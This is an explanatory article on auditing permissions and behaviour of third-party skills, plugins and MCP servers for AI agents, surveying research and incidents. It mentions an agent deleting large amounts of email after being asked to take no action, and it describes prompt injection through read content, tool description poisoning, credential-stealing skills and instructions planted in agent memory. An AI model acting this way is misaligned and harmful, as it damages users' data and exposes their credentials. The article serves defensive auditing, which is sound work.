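# Auditing the permissions and behaviour of skills and plugins for AI agents

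## What skills and plugins are, and what an agent lets them do

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it read files, run programs and use online services. Users extend their agents with reusable third-party components. A component may be a skill (a folder of written instructions, often with scripts), a plugin (an installable package that can hold several kinds of add-on) or an MCP server (a program that offers tools over a common protocol). Most come from registries, which are public catalogues anyone can install from.

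Auditing a component means finding out what it can reach and what it does with that reach, then deciding whether to allow it. Audits are needed because a component usually works with the access that the agent already has. Kapner (2026) writes in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that installing a plugin for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, gives third-party code full access to the user's terminal, local files and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that every program the user starts can read, and they often include passwords and service keys.

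### The agent host, the model and the tools

A language model only produces text. The agent host is the program that runs the model, gives it tools, turns some of its text into actions and determines which actions need the user's approval. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use the software developer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

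The loop starts when the host receives an event, such as a message from the user or a scheduled trigger. The host combines the session's history, any stored memory, and descriptions of the available tools and skills into a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. It adds the user's request and sends the list of messages to the model. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the host parses it, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the host reaches its step limit.

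A tool here is a program with defined arguments, such as one that writes a file or searches the web for a phrase. The shell command is the broadest tool because the model can use it to start nearly any program the user could. Hosts therefore add approval steps before it runs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode starts with read-only permissions and requires the user's approval to edit files, run tests or execute commands, except for a fixed set of harmless commands. The user can approve an action once or allow it from then on.

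Everything in the message list is text, and the model has no dependable way to tell the user's request from a sentence in a web page that a tool has just fetched. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the agent reads text in some content and follows it as an instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers dealt with it by sending the query and the values separately, so that a value could never become part of the query. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw this comparison in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* and point out that skills have no such separation. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. Hosts usually add warnings against injection to the system prompt, but these are also just text, and later text can override them.

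### What each kind of component contains

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which opens with a short header of labelled fields. The header must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. An optional, experimental field, `allowed-tools`, lists tools the skill is pre-approved to use. The rest of the file contains instructions in ordinary prose, with no restriction on format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, templates and any other files.

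A skill describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses at runtime which tools to call. Pirch and colleagues call it a common misconception that a skill is a program with a fixed order of steps. The same skill can produce different actions with a different model, task or surrounding conversation, so an auditor cannot fully know its behaviour from reading SKILL.md, however closely.

A plugin can bundle skills with other components. Those listed for Claude Code in Anthropic's *Plugins reference* include specialised subagents, MCP servers, language servers (programs that analyse source code), hooks and monitors. A hook is a handler that the host triggers on an event, such as the start of a session or an edit, and it may run a shell command. A monitor is a shell command that runs outside any sandbox for as long as the session lasts. Both run without a decision by the model, so a plugin can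 act in a session even if the user never asks for what it offers. Claude Code can list a plugin's components before installation, but Anthropic notes that for plugins from a local or custom marketplace, it may instead show a notice that the components will be discovered at installation.

An MCP server is a program that runs either on the user's own machine or as a remote service. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the host opens one client connection to each server, which can then offer data, prompt templates and tools that the model can call. The protocol uses "capabilities" to mean features such as support for tools or prompt templates, and its 2026 version lets a client ask which ones a server supports before making any other request. In an audit, a capability is a kind of action that a component can bring about, such as reading files or sending data over the network.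 Even an accurate declaration that a server supports tools therefore doesn't show whether one of those tools deletes files.

### From ChatGPT plugins to skill registries

OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, introduced in 2023, were the first major attempt at a mechanism of this type, and in several respects the most confined. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, each plugin came with a typed list of permitted operations, the model composed web requests from that list, and the plugin's code ran entirely on its provider's servers. Users switched plugins on for one conversation at a time, and a plugin had to pass a review before it entered the store. Writing a plugin required programming skill, complex procedures did not fit the format, and few people used plugins. OpenAI shut them down on April 9, 2024.

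Anthropic then released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It lets each application and tool implement a shared protocol once, where connecting ten applications to twenty tools could otherwise take two hundred separate integrations. But the arrangement is looser, because servers may run locally with the user's own access and people typically install them straight from source repositories. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls MCP the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools, and reports that the version of July 28, 2026 shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

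Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on December 18 of that year. The standard now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is under the Linux Foundation. Several dozen products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. A skill needs no code, so almost anyone can write one.

Li, Wu and colleagues see security as declining at each step in this history, which seems right for the user's own machine. The old plugins were somewhat less secure than this comparison suggests, because a provider could do as it liked with data that had reached its server. But the ChatGPT plugin's list of operations was binding, and neither successor has an equivalent that is binding in every host.

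The registries grew quickly. In June 2026, SkillsMP had over 1.9 million public skill files and ClawHub had over 65,000 skills, according to *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The two counts are not directly comparable, because SkillsMP indexes files it collects from the code-hosting site GitHub, presumably including abandoned experiments and copies, while ClawHub hosts skills that their authors submit. Li, Wu and colleagues write that the major community marketplaces impose no mandatory security review, whereas Li, Fu and colleagues describe ClawHub as scanning each submission before it labels a skill clean.

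### How a skill loads

Consider an invented skill called "expense-report". Its folder holds a SKILL.md and one Python script, and the script depends on one third-party library whose version the author has not pinned, that is, fixed to one exact release. The script does four things. It reads receipts from a folder, takes an accounting key from the environment, posts the totals to the accounting service, and sends a diagnostic log to the skill's author. The skill declares only file reading. Its SKILL.md might look like this:

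```
---
name: expense-report
description: Prepares an expense report from a folder of receipts.
allowed-tools: Read
---
Run scripts/report.py on the folder the user names.
Then show the user the totals.
```

When a session starts, the host searches the places where skills are stored, usually a folder in the current project and another in the user's home directory. It gives the model the name and description of each skill it finds. These take up 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill, according to Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for developers of hosts. At this stage the model has only one sentence about "expense-report".

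The user then asks for the March expenses. In most hosts, the model decides whether a skill applies by comparing the request with the sk
descriptions, without any keyword matching. An author can therefore make a skill load more often by writing a broad description. If the model picks "expense-report", it reads the body of SKILL.md into its context, which then contains the skill's instructions as well as the user's. The same guide advises hosts to keep this text when they trim a long conversation, so the instructions can still affect the model well after the expenses are done.

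In the last step the model follows the instructions and has the host run the script. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that a script can run without its source entering the context, and counts this as an advantage because running code takes less compute than generating text and gives the same result every time. The model receives only the script's output. With "expense-report", it gets a set of totals but doesn't see the key, the posting or the log unless the script prints them, so asking the agent afterwards what the skill did is a poor substitute for an audit.

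If the host requires approval before running commands, the user will see a request to run `report.py`. A user who approves it is approving whatever is in the file and in the current release of the library.

### Whose access a component uses

Installing "expense-report" copies a folder to disk. The folder's author can then direct how the agent uses the rights its session already has. The operating system creates no new account and grants no new rights.

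Security engineers call such rights ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because of who started it and where it runs, without needing separate permission for each thing it uses. The script runs as the user, so it can open the receipts folder and the folder beside it. It takes the accounting key from the environment, where it could also read every other key.

Li, Wu and colleagues define *A* as all the actions available to the agent and *D* as the actions that a skill declares. The user looks at *D* and approves, but the approval grants *A*, because the specification does not require *D* to be complete or require a host to confine the skill to it. The "expense-report" skill declares only file reading, so the difference between the two sets is everything else the agent can do, including the two network transmissions. The researchers call this mismatch the consent gap, and add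 that the approval lasts into later sessions without the user being asked again.

The size of *A* depends on the host. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full privileges under Claude Code, which has since added optional file and network isolation. Installation can also enlarge *A* indirectly. If a user puts the accounting key into the environment so that "expense-report" will work, the session gains a credential that every other component in it may be able to read.

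Ambient authority leads to the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, describing a compiler that was allowed to write to a protected directory and that a user could cause to overwrite a billing file there. An agent is a deputy of this kind because it has the user's access and tends to follow instructions in text. If one of the March receipts contained an instruction to the agent, and the agent followed it, the sender of the receipt would be using the user's access. The Model Context Protocol (2025) documentation uses the term for a narrower case, in which a server relaying requests to another service lets an attacker benefit from consent that the user gave earlier. The documentation requires such servers to obtain consent separately for each client. The diagnostic log in "expense-report"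 is a different case, because the script sends it directly and no one has to manipulate the model.

The classic remedy is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. It requires every program and user to operate with only the privileges needed for the job. "expense-report" would therefore get one folder, one key and one network address, if the user's task requires all three.

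Phones come closer to this. A phone app runs as a separate party with its own confined storage, and if it tries to read the contacts without permission, the operating system blocks it, whatever the app's code does. The operating system cannot recognise a skill as a separate party, because the skill's instructions become part of the model's context and its script runs as one more of the user's processes. Enforcement is therefore left to the host, and hosts vary. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the control on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, much as if a phone app enforced its own permissions. Support for the `allowed-tools` field also varies. Li, Wu and colleagues report that Claude Code uses it when authorising tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building one's own agents, does not read it at all. The specification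 describes the field as a list of approvals given in advance, so the entry `Read` in "expense-report" may spare the user a question about reading files, but it does not block the skill from using any other tool.

Phone permissions are coarse too. An app with access to both the photos and the network can upload the photos for any purpose. But the phone's owner can at least rely on the operating system to block access the app hasn't been granted. The user of "expense-report" has no such protection unless the host, or whoever configures it, restricts what the script can access.

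## Harms an audit should look for

A component that acts with the user's access can do harm in three ways. Its author may be malicious, an honest author may have left a flaw that somebody else can exploit, or the component may have more access than its job requires, so that any attack or mistake does more damage. An audit should check for each separately, because each calls for a different response. A user should remove a malicious component and replace every key it could have read. If the component has a flaw or too much access, the user may be able to keep it once the flaw is repaired or the access is reduced.

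### Malice, flaws and excess authority

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills, counts a skill as malicious if it shows harmful behaviour, such as collecting credentials, and its implementation points to deliberate abuse rather than a bug. The harmful part may be in the instructions, as in an example from *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), where a skill for summarising data tables contains a harmful directive disguised as a validation step. It may also be in the code. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud backup skill with 2,847 downloads whose script collected service keys and login credentials and sent them to an outside address. With MCP servers, it may also be in the tool description, which the model reads and the protocol does not check. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026)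 uses the term "tool description poisoning" for a description that misleads the model into calling a tool with harmful arguments.

According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, the dominant pattern is conventional malware that the skill presents as part of the user's task. For example, a skill may describe reading credentials as setting up authentication. An auditor therefore has to check what a skill actually does rather than rely on its description.

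A flaw requires no bad intent from the author. A skill's instructions may tell the agent to read posts on a public forum, where anyone can leave text that the agent then follows. The unpinned library in "expense-report" is a flaw in code, because whoever controls the library's next release controls part of what the script does. A tool description can be flawed if it sets no limits on an argument. If a tool for reading receipts accepts any file path, an injected instruction could direct it to a private file. The software that connects a host to a server can have flaws too. Shen and colleagues cite CVE-2025-6514, a vulnerability in the package mcp-remote that allowed a malicious server to run commands on the user's machine.

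A skill or plugin can have more authority than it needs without being malicious or flawed. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks published by a software non-profit, gives the example of a weather assistant that reads a file containing all of the agent's service keys. The excess authority may come from an instruction to open that file, or from a script that takes administrator rights to install an ordinary package. With an MCP server, it may come from a tool description that includes deleting records when the user only needs to look them up. OWASP also describes an incident that involved no attacker. Summer Yue of Meta AI asked the agent OpenClaw to review her inbox without taking any action, and it deleted large amounts of email before anyone stopped it.

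The diagnostic log that "expense-report" sends to its author is harder to classify. It would be malicious if the author designed it to collect other people's receipts, and a flaw if the script copied the accounting key into it by mistake. Even a log containing only error messages would be excess authority unless the user's task required it.

### The SkillScan survey

Most published figures on unsafe skills merge these questions. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP. They removed duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared. SkillScan, a detection tool they built, found at least one vulnerability pattern in 8,126 (26.1%) of the remaining 31,132 skills.

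The researchers took four broad categories from existing security frameworks and derived 14 patterns by reading a sample of 500 skills. Data exfiltration, or sending private data to outside parties, appeared in 13.3% of all skills. Privilege escalation, or reaching beyond the skill's stated purpose, appeared in 11.8%. Supply-chain risks, such as unpinned libraries and code that a skill downloads when it runs, appeared in 7.4%, and prompt injection appeared in 0.7%. A skill could fall into several categories.

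SkillScan starts with two automatic filters. One searches the instructions and scripts for suspicious strings, such as web requests or reads of environment variables. The other, an open-source library called LLM Guard, runs ten checks for things like invisible text and embedded passwords. If either filter flagged a skill, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read it in full and returned a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. The model reviewed 12,847 skills this way. A vulnerability counted if the model confirmed it with a confidence of at least 0.6, but the model needed 0.8 to overturn a finding from the string search. The researchers set the higher threshold for overturning findings because they preferred false alarms to missed vulnerabilities.

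To validate the tool, two security researchers independently labelled 200 skills that had not been used to build it, without seeing its output. After a third person helped settle their disagreements, 63 skills counted as vulnerable. SkillScan found 52 of those and wrongly flagged 8 others. That gives a precision of 86.7% (the share of flagged skills that were vulnerable) and a recall of 82.5% (the share of vulnerable skills that it flagged). The string search alone had a recall of 91.2% but a precision of only 71.4%, so the model removed many false alarms but also some real findings.

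This is decent evidence that SkillScan's findings match those of human experts who apply the same 14 definitions to the same files, but weaker evidence that the skills would do harm when run. The researchers ran only 25 skills, all of which SkillScan had flagged with high confidence, and saw exploitable behaviour in 72% of them. The share among all flagged skills is probably lower.

The prompt injection figure also deserves some doubt. The researchers labelled 37 of the 200 skills in the validation set (18.5%) as containing prompt injection, compared with 0.7% in the full collection. They balanced the set by registry and structure, which seems too little to explain such a gap. Li, Wu and colleagues cite the survey as showing that injection was the most common class of vulnerability, but by SkillScan's count it was the rarest.

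Liu and colleagues' 26.1% includes malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm. They call all of these "vulnerabilities" because their method cannot reliably tell them apart. They also graded each skill by its most serious pattern. About half of the flagged skills, 12.8% of the total, had only low-severity patterns, namely unpinned dependencies or excessive permissions. Another 8.1% had medium-severity patterns, and 5.2% had high-severity ones, which the researchers consider suggestive of malice or immediately exploitable. Even the 5.2% is not a malware rate, since the researchers reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand and found clear signs of malicious intent in 23.

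"expense-report" would probably count as a vulnerable skill. It uses an unpinned library (low severity) and sends data to a fixed outside address (medium severity), though neither fact is enough to show whether its author means harm.

### Two audits of ClawHub

Snyk (2026), a security company that offers its own scanner for skills, published ToxicSkills, a study of 3,984 skills, on February 5, 2026. Snyk says in one place that the skills came from ClawHub and skills.sh, and in another that they came from ClawHub. It found at least one security flaw in 36.82% of them and at least one critical flaw in 13.4%. Its reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads.

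The study's headline is misleading. It refers to 1,467 malicious payloads, but 1,467 is the number of skills with a flaw of any severity. It also gives the rate of prompt injection as 36%, while Snyk's own table gives 2.6% for ClawHub. The most common finding in that table, at 17.7%, is exposure to third-party content, meaning that a skill reads web pages, social media or other outside text. Snyk notes that many such skills are benign by design. A further 8.7% have direct access to money, which is to be expected in a skill for making payments.

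Snyk reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular ones. The same detectors probably helped to find those malicious skills, which would make this a weak test. Snyk's Agent Scan caught 28.7% of the malicious samples in *MalSkillBench*.

*ClawdPwned* is an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills against OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, which is more general than OWASP's list for skills. It identifies 49 skills as likely malicious. One of them harvested full credit card details and made purchases on its own, and another put an attacker's content into the agent's memory. The audit reports that 92.4% of the malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but no whole number out of 49 gives that percentage, so the figure must come from a different count.

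### Why the published rates differ

A large part of the difference comes from what counts as a finding. SkillScan counts an unpinned library, which was the most frequent pattern in a sample of 1,218 skills that Liu and colleagues examined more closely. None of Snyk's eight policies mentions it. Snyk counts reading outside content, which is not among SkillScan's 14 patterns. The 26.1% and 36.82% figures therefore measure different things, and the gap between them cannot show that one registry is more dangerous than another.

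The registries differ, however. Skills.rest, like SkillsMP, indexes public repositories, and Liu and colleagues sampled both about two months after Anthropic introduced the format. Snyk scanned ClawHub just after attackers had flooded it, which probably raised the share of malicious skills it found. Liu and colleagues suspect that malicious skills were overrepresented among the 7,353 they could no longer retrieve, which would make the share they measured too low.

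The reported rate of malicious skills depends most on whether an audit counts only those that somebody judged malicious. By that count, Snyk found 76 and *ClawdPwned* found 49, each 1.9% of the sample. The two results are not fully independent, since both audits drew on ClawHub and both name skills from the same two publisher accounts. They still suggest that about one skill in fifty on ClawHub was malicious at that time, far fewer than the headline rates imply. In the SkillScan survey of two registries, the 23 skills with clear signs of malice are under 0.1% of the total, but this is a minimum because the researchers reviewed only 87 skills by hand.

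Context can also change the meaning of a finding. *Context Matters* (2026) compares each skill that scanners have marked as high-risk with the repository around it. It checks whether the project's documentation and code fit the skill's stated purpose, and how old, active and popular the project is. A skill that reads cloud credentials looks less suspicious in an established cloud management project than in a repository unrelated to the cloud.

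Security tools published as skills are the clearest case of inflated rates. A skill for testing a company's defences has to look for exposed passwords and sensitive files, so it resembles malware to a scanner. SkillScan flagged 67.4% of the security skills in the 1,218-skill sample, more than in any other category. Liu and colleagues then reviewed 60 of the flagged skills by hand and judged that 68.3% were behaving as legitimate tools do, which lowered the category's rate to 21.4%. The other categories had no such review, so their rates may also be too high. Excluding security skills lowers the overall rate only slightly, from 26.1% to 24.8%. An auditor should treat an alarm about a security tool as a reason for manual review, as Liu and colleagues recommend.

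### ClawHavoc

According to OWASP, attackers registered as developers on ClawHub and uploaded 341 malicious skills from January 27 to 29, 2026, 335 of which delivered the same password-stealing program. Koi Security named the campaign ClawHavoc and published the first analysis on February 1. By February 5, the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which was responsible for 677.

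Li, Wu and colleagues report that ClawHub accepted skills from any account more than a week old. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. At the peak, five of the seven most-downloaded skills on ClawHub were malware.

The skills stole passwords saved in browsers, cryptocurrency wallet keys, keys for AI services and the keys developers use to log in to other machines. They also wrote instructions into the agent's memory files, which could influence later sessions even after the user removed the skill. Snyk therefore advises users who have installed untrusted skills to check these files and replace their credentials. The number of people who lost data is unclear, and the download counts are unreliable because the attackers inflated them.

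The total of 1,184 is hard to reconcile with the 76 confirmed cases in Snyk's scan of the same week. Much of the difference may be because Koi had already begun a removal effort and Snyk counted only cases its reviewers had confirmed. ClawHub introduced automated scanning only after the campaign, along with a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware.

Li, Wu and colleagues describe a malicious skill on skills.sh that reached more than 1.7 million installations during July 2026 and collected developers' credentials. The platforms removed it within twelve hours of being told, but copies remained in other repositories and on users' machines. An auditor should therefore not treat popularity as evidence of safety, or assume that removing a skill from a registry ends the incident.

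### From harms to a checklist

OWASP lists ten risks for skills. It rates malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical. It rates over-privileged skills, insecure metadata, unsafe deserialization (a host reading a skill's files in a way that lets code in them run) and weak isolation as high, and update drift, poor scanning, missing governance and reuse across platforms as medium. Each entry includes attack scenarios and countermeasures, and an auditor can turn many of the countermeasures into checks. For example, to find over-privileged skills, the auditor would check whether a skill has its own credentials or shares the agent's, whether its network access is limited to named domains, and whether it can write to the agent's memory.

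Li, Wu and colleagues arrange 19 attack scenarios in seven categories. They follow an attack from the way a skill reaches the user, through what it does when active, to effects that outlast the session or spread to other agents. The two schemes overlap on most of what an auditor would check in a component:

| What to check | OWASP risk | Category in Li, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who published it, and does its name imitate another product? | Supply-chain compromise, insecure metadata | Supply-chain compromise |
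| Does it take harmful actions that its description omits? | Malicious skills | Prompt injection, code execution, data exfiltration |
| Does it reach files, keys or addresses beyond its stated function? | Over-privileged skills | Consent abuse |
| Does it load libraries or code that can change later? | Supply-chain compromise | Code execution |
| Can it write to the agent's memory or settings? | Malicious skills, over-privileged skills | Persistence |
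| Could its content change after approval? | Update drift | Consent abuse |

The academic scheme assumes an adversary, so it has no natural category for an incident like the deleted inbox, which involved an honest user and no attacker. OWASP lists that case under over-privileged skills. An auditor who used only the academic scheme could therefore overlook permissions that could cause harm by accident. OWASP's list, however, mixes properties of a component with properties of the organisation using it. An auditor cannot find "no governance" by inspecting a skill, so that entry belongs in a review of the organisation.

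Li, Wu and colleagues mark how strong the public evidence for each scenario is and whether it can be prevented under the present skill specification, which a ranking by severity does not show. They judge that nine of the 19 scenarios are preventable now and eight require a change to the specification. Two remain open problems: malicious instructions written into SKILL.md, and copies of a skill that survive its removal from a registry. For the ten scenarios that are not preventable now, an auditor cannot count on finding or fixing the problem in the skill itself, and has to limit what the skill could do if the audit missed something.

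The evidence in OWASP's list needs checking before anyone relies on it. For example, OWASP states that all of Snyk's confirmed malicious skills combined harmful code with prompt injection, but Snyk's figure is 91%. OWASP also recommends rejecting any skill that does not declare its permissions for files, network, shell and tools. The skill specification does not require this declaration, so the rule would exclude "expense-report" and probably most skills in the registries. An auditor who wants to consider such skills has to compile the list of permissions from the skills' files.

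## Listing what a component can reach

A capability inventory lists the kinds of action a component can cause and cites the evidence for each in the component's files. An auditor usually has to compile it from scratch because the skill format has no field for it. The closest field is `allowed-tools`, but anyone who read it as a list of permissions would wrongly conclude that "expense-report" only reads files.

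### What the allowed-tools field does

The field approves tools in advance but doesn't block any others. According to Anthropic, the approval in Claude Code lasts from when someone invokes the skill until the user sends the next message. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same kind of advance approval in GitHub Copilot CLI, another coding agent, and stresses that the host's policy determines what a skill may do.

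An entry can approve more than it seems to. The Agent Skills specification gives the example `Bash(git:*)`, which approves every command in the version-control program git, including the one that uploads files to a remote repository. In Claude Code, an entry can also approve a script in the skill's own folder. If "expense-report" had such an entry, its script could read the accounting key and send both transmissions without a prompt to the user.

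Claude Code applies the field even when it runs non-interactively in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic therefore recommends reviewing the field in a repository's skills before running Claude Code there. An organisation can also make Claude Code ignore the field, so that the listed tools go through normal approval.

The field also cannot express access to credentials, because it lists only tools, and reading the accounting key is not a tool. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) profiled 6,309 listings from two registries and found only one other place where an author could declare such access, an optional free-text field called `compatibility` that holds up to 500 characters. No analyser can check that text against a skill's code, so even a careful author could not declare that "expense-report" uses the key in a form that software could verify.

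### Reading the files and recording evidence

To compile an inventory, the auditor reads every file, extracts capabilities from the instructions and the code separately, records the evidence for each capability, resolves the dependencies, and compares the result with the declaration.

"Every file" includes those that the instructions never mention. Pandey and colleagues found a family of listings with a setup script that writes lasting settings for the agent, although no skill file refers to it. The script never ran in their sandbox, so only someone who opened it would have known what it could do. If a skill folder contains the file `.claude-plugin/plugin.json`, Claude Code loads the folder as a plugin. A plugin can include hooks and MCP servers, which need their own entries.

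A fixed list of capabilities is a helpful starting point. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes one with 21 kinds of protected object in eight groups, including separate entries for environment variables and secrets. To test it, two of the researchers read 1,260 skills from SkillsMP and, without consulting the list, noted each object that the instructions told the agent to act on. The list covered 1,407 of the 1,408 objects they noted. This shows that the list is broad enough for most skills, but not that a reader will find everything. In 476 of the skills, the two researchers found no explicit instruction to act on such an object.

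Readers also disagree. The two readers scored 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two researchers later scored 0.91 when they chose permissions from the finished list for a smaller set of skills. They could also run the skills this time, so the list may not explain all of the improvement. Still, an auditor who works from a fixed list will probably produce an inventory that a colleague can reproduce. A second reader is worthwhile for components that handle money or credentials.

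Code and instructions need separate treatment because they provide different kinds of evidence. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, use conventional program analysis for code and a language model for prose. Their Python analyser can trace data from a source, such as an environment variable, to a destination, such as a network request. The system reports the file for a finding, along with the line number for code or the quoted passage for prose. But for 13.9% of the capability mismatches, it inferred the capability from a combination of other findings and could not point to a specific place. An auditor should mark such entries as inferences so that nobody mistakes them for observations.

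A single file can contain both code and instructions. In Claude Code, a SKILL.md file can include shell commands, marked with an exclamation mark, that the host runs before the model reads the text. The host checks these commands against the user's permission rules but doesn't prompt the user. They belong with the code.

A skill's prose can also both declare what the skill offers and instruct the agent. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats an instruction to run a synchronisation script and upload its result as part of what the skill does, but a sample command that illustrates a supported option as a claim about what the skill offers. Counting that claim as evidence of behaviour would mean checking the skill author's statement against itself.

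Their tool stores each finding as a record with four parts, and the format also suits a manual audit. The parts are the condition under which an action happens, the object it affects, its effect, and its location in the files. Suppose the main lines of the script in "expense-report" look like this, leaving out the definitions of `send` and the two addresses:

```
1  import os, sys
2  from receipt_tools import read_folder
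3  totals, log = read_folder(sys.argv[1])
4  key = os.environ["ACCOUNTING_KEY"]
5  send(ACCOUNTING_SERVICE, totals, key)
6  send(AUTHOR_LOG_SERVER, log)
7  print(totals)
```

For the diagnostic log, the auditor would record that the author's log server (object) receives a log (effect) on every run (condition), and that this happens at `report.py` line 6 (location). Line 3 shows that the script accepts any folder the model passes to it, so it can reach more than receipts. Line 3 also shows that the log comes from the third-party library, so the auditor cannot tell what the log contains without reading the library.

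### Why shell access needs its own breakdown

Because a shell command can start nearly any program, a component with shell access can read and write files, read environment variables, install software and contact other machines, unless the host or the operating system prevents it. Removing the component's other tools does little to limit this access. For example, Claude Code's `disallowed-tools` field removes tools while a skill is active, but a skill without the file-reading tool can still read files through the shell.

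A useful inventory records shell access as the outer limit and lists beneath it each action that the files show evidence of. If an auditor wrote only "shell access", a skill that counts words could look identical to one that uploads documents. Listing only what the current script does would leave out everything else the agent could run if the instructions, or text it reads in a receipt, led it to.

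Pan and colleagues automate this breakdown. When a skill tries to run a shell command, their system has a small read-only agent examine the command and any scripts it refers to. The agent lists the narrower capabilities they require, and the system checks those against the skill's permissions. In one example, a skill for editing Word documents had permission to read files, and somebody had added a plausible instruction to run a backup script. The command looked harmless, but the script would have sent data over the network, which the skill had no permission to do.

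For "expense-report", the evidence of shell access is the instruction in SKILL.md to run `report.py`. The breakdown comes from the script.

### Resolving dependencies

A library runs with the same access as the script that loads it, so its capabilities belong in the inventory too. For each dependency, the auditor has to check that the package exists, who publishes it, and which version the component will install. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 (99%) of the 2,871 listings that declared a dependency left at least one unpinned. In 75 listings, a dependency came from a host that an outsider might be able to take over.

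Finding a package under the right name is not enough, because someone else may have registered that name. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of two packages on the Python package index, `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`. Slack had no official MCP server at the time, and the installation command didn't show that the packages were unofficial. A listing in the official MCP registry wouldn't have been enough either, because publishers only have to prove that they own a code repository or a domain, and nobody has to review the code. Pandey and colleagues' check has the same gap, since it confirms that a package exists but doesn't look for similar names.

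At the first audit of "expense-report", the auditor should record and inspect the library release that the skill currently installs. The skill's author hasn't pinned the library to a release, so the entry is valid only until the next one comes out.

### Comparing the inventory with the declaration

Once both lists use the same vocabulary, the comparison is simple set arithmetic. Let *D* again be what the author declares, and let *B* be the capabilities for which the files contain evidence. *B* is usually much smaller than the set of everything the agent could do, which Li, Wu and colleagues call *A*. Two differences matter:

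- *B* \ *D*, the capabilities that are present but undeclared
- *D* \ *B*, the capabilities that are declared but unused

For "expense-report", *D* contains only file reading. *B* contains file reading, shell execution, credential access and network transmission. The undeclared set therefore has three members, and the unused set is empty. The full inventory has more rows than this because it separates the two transmissions and includes the library:

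| Capability | Declared | Inferred from the files | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Yes, as `Read` | Yes, in any folder the model passes to the script | `report.py` line 3 |
| Run shell commands | No | Yes | SKILL.md: "Run scripts/report.py" |
| Read credentials | No, the field has no term for it | Yes, the accounting key | `report.py` line 4 |
| Send data to the accounting service | No | Yes, the totals and the key | `report.py` line 5 |
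| Send data to the skill's author | No | Yes, a log with unknown contents | `report.py` line 6 |
| Run third-party code | No | Yes, in whatever version is current | `report.py` line 2, no version in any file |
| Write files | No | Unknown until someone reads the library | No evidence in the skill's own files |

The last row is marked "unknown" because failing to find a capability doesn't prove that it is absent. Meng and colleagues follow the same rule. Their tool reports a behaviour as missing only after it has searched every place where the behaviour could occur.

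The script opens the receipts without using `Read`, the host's own file-reading tool, so the first row isn't a real match. The declaration lets the skill use `Read` without asking the user, although the skill doesn't need it, and omits the three capabilities the skill does use. Whether the March expenses justify any of those capabilities is a separate judgement.

Each transmission has its own row because the destination matters. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their flow analysis records the type of destination but not its address, so sending data to a skill's own service looks the same as sending it anywhere else. In their system, lines 5 and 6 would both count as network access.

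Mismatches of this kind are very common. Wu and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks compared declarations with files for 49,943 skills in the registry of the agent OpenClaw. They found at least one mismatch in 80.0% or 91.0% of the skills, depending on how they counted. They defined declarations broadly, to include a skill's description as well as its structured fields. Their classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversight and similar causes, and 18.9% to hostile intent.

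The hostile share was 10% for files, 12% for running programs, 37% for network access and 56% for credentials. An auditor could use these percentages to decide what to read first, starting with undeclared credential access. But they are weak evidence about any one author because the researchers did not validate the intent labels.

Automated comparison is better at flagging inconsistent skills than at locating the inconsistencies. Meng and colleagues tested SkillConsist on 633 skills that people had reviewed, 319 of which had an inconsistency. The tool caught 89.0% of the inconsistent skills, and 86.9% of the skills it flagged were inconsistent. When it had to locate the individual inconsistencies, it found 58.1% of them, and 67.6% of the locations it reported were correct. Such a tool can help an auditor decide which skills to read first, but it can't replace reading them.

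### The survey of 6,309 listings

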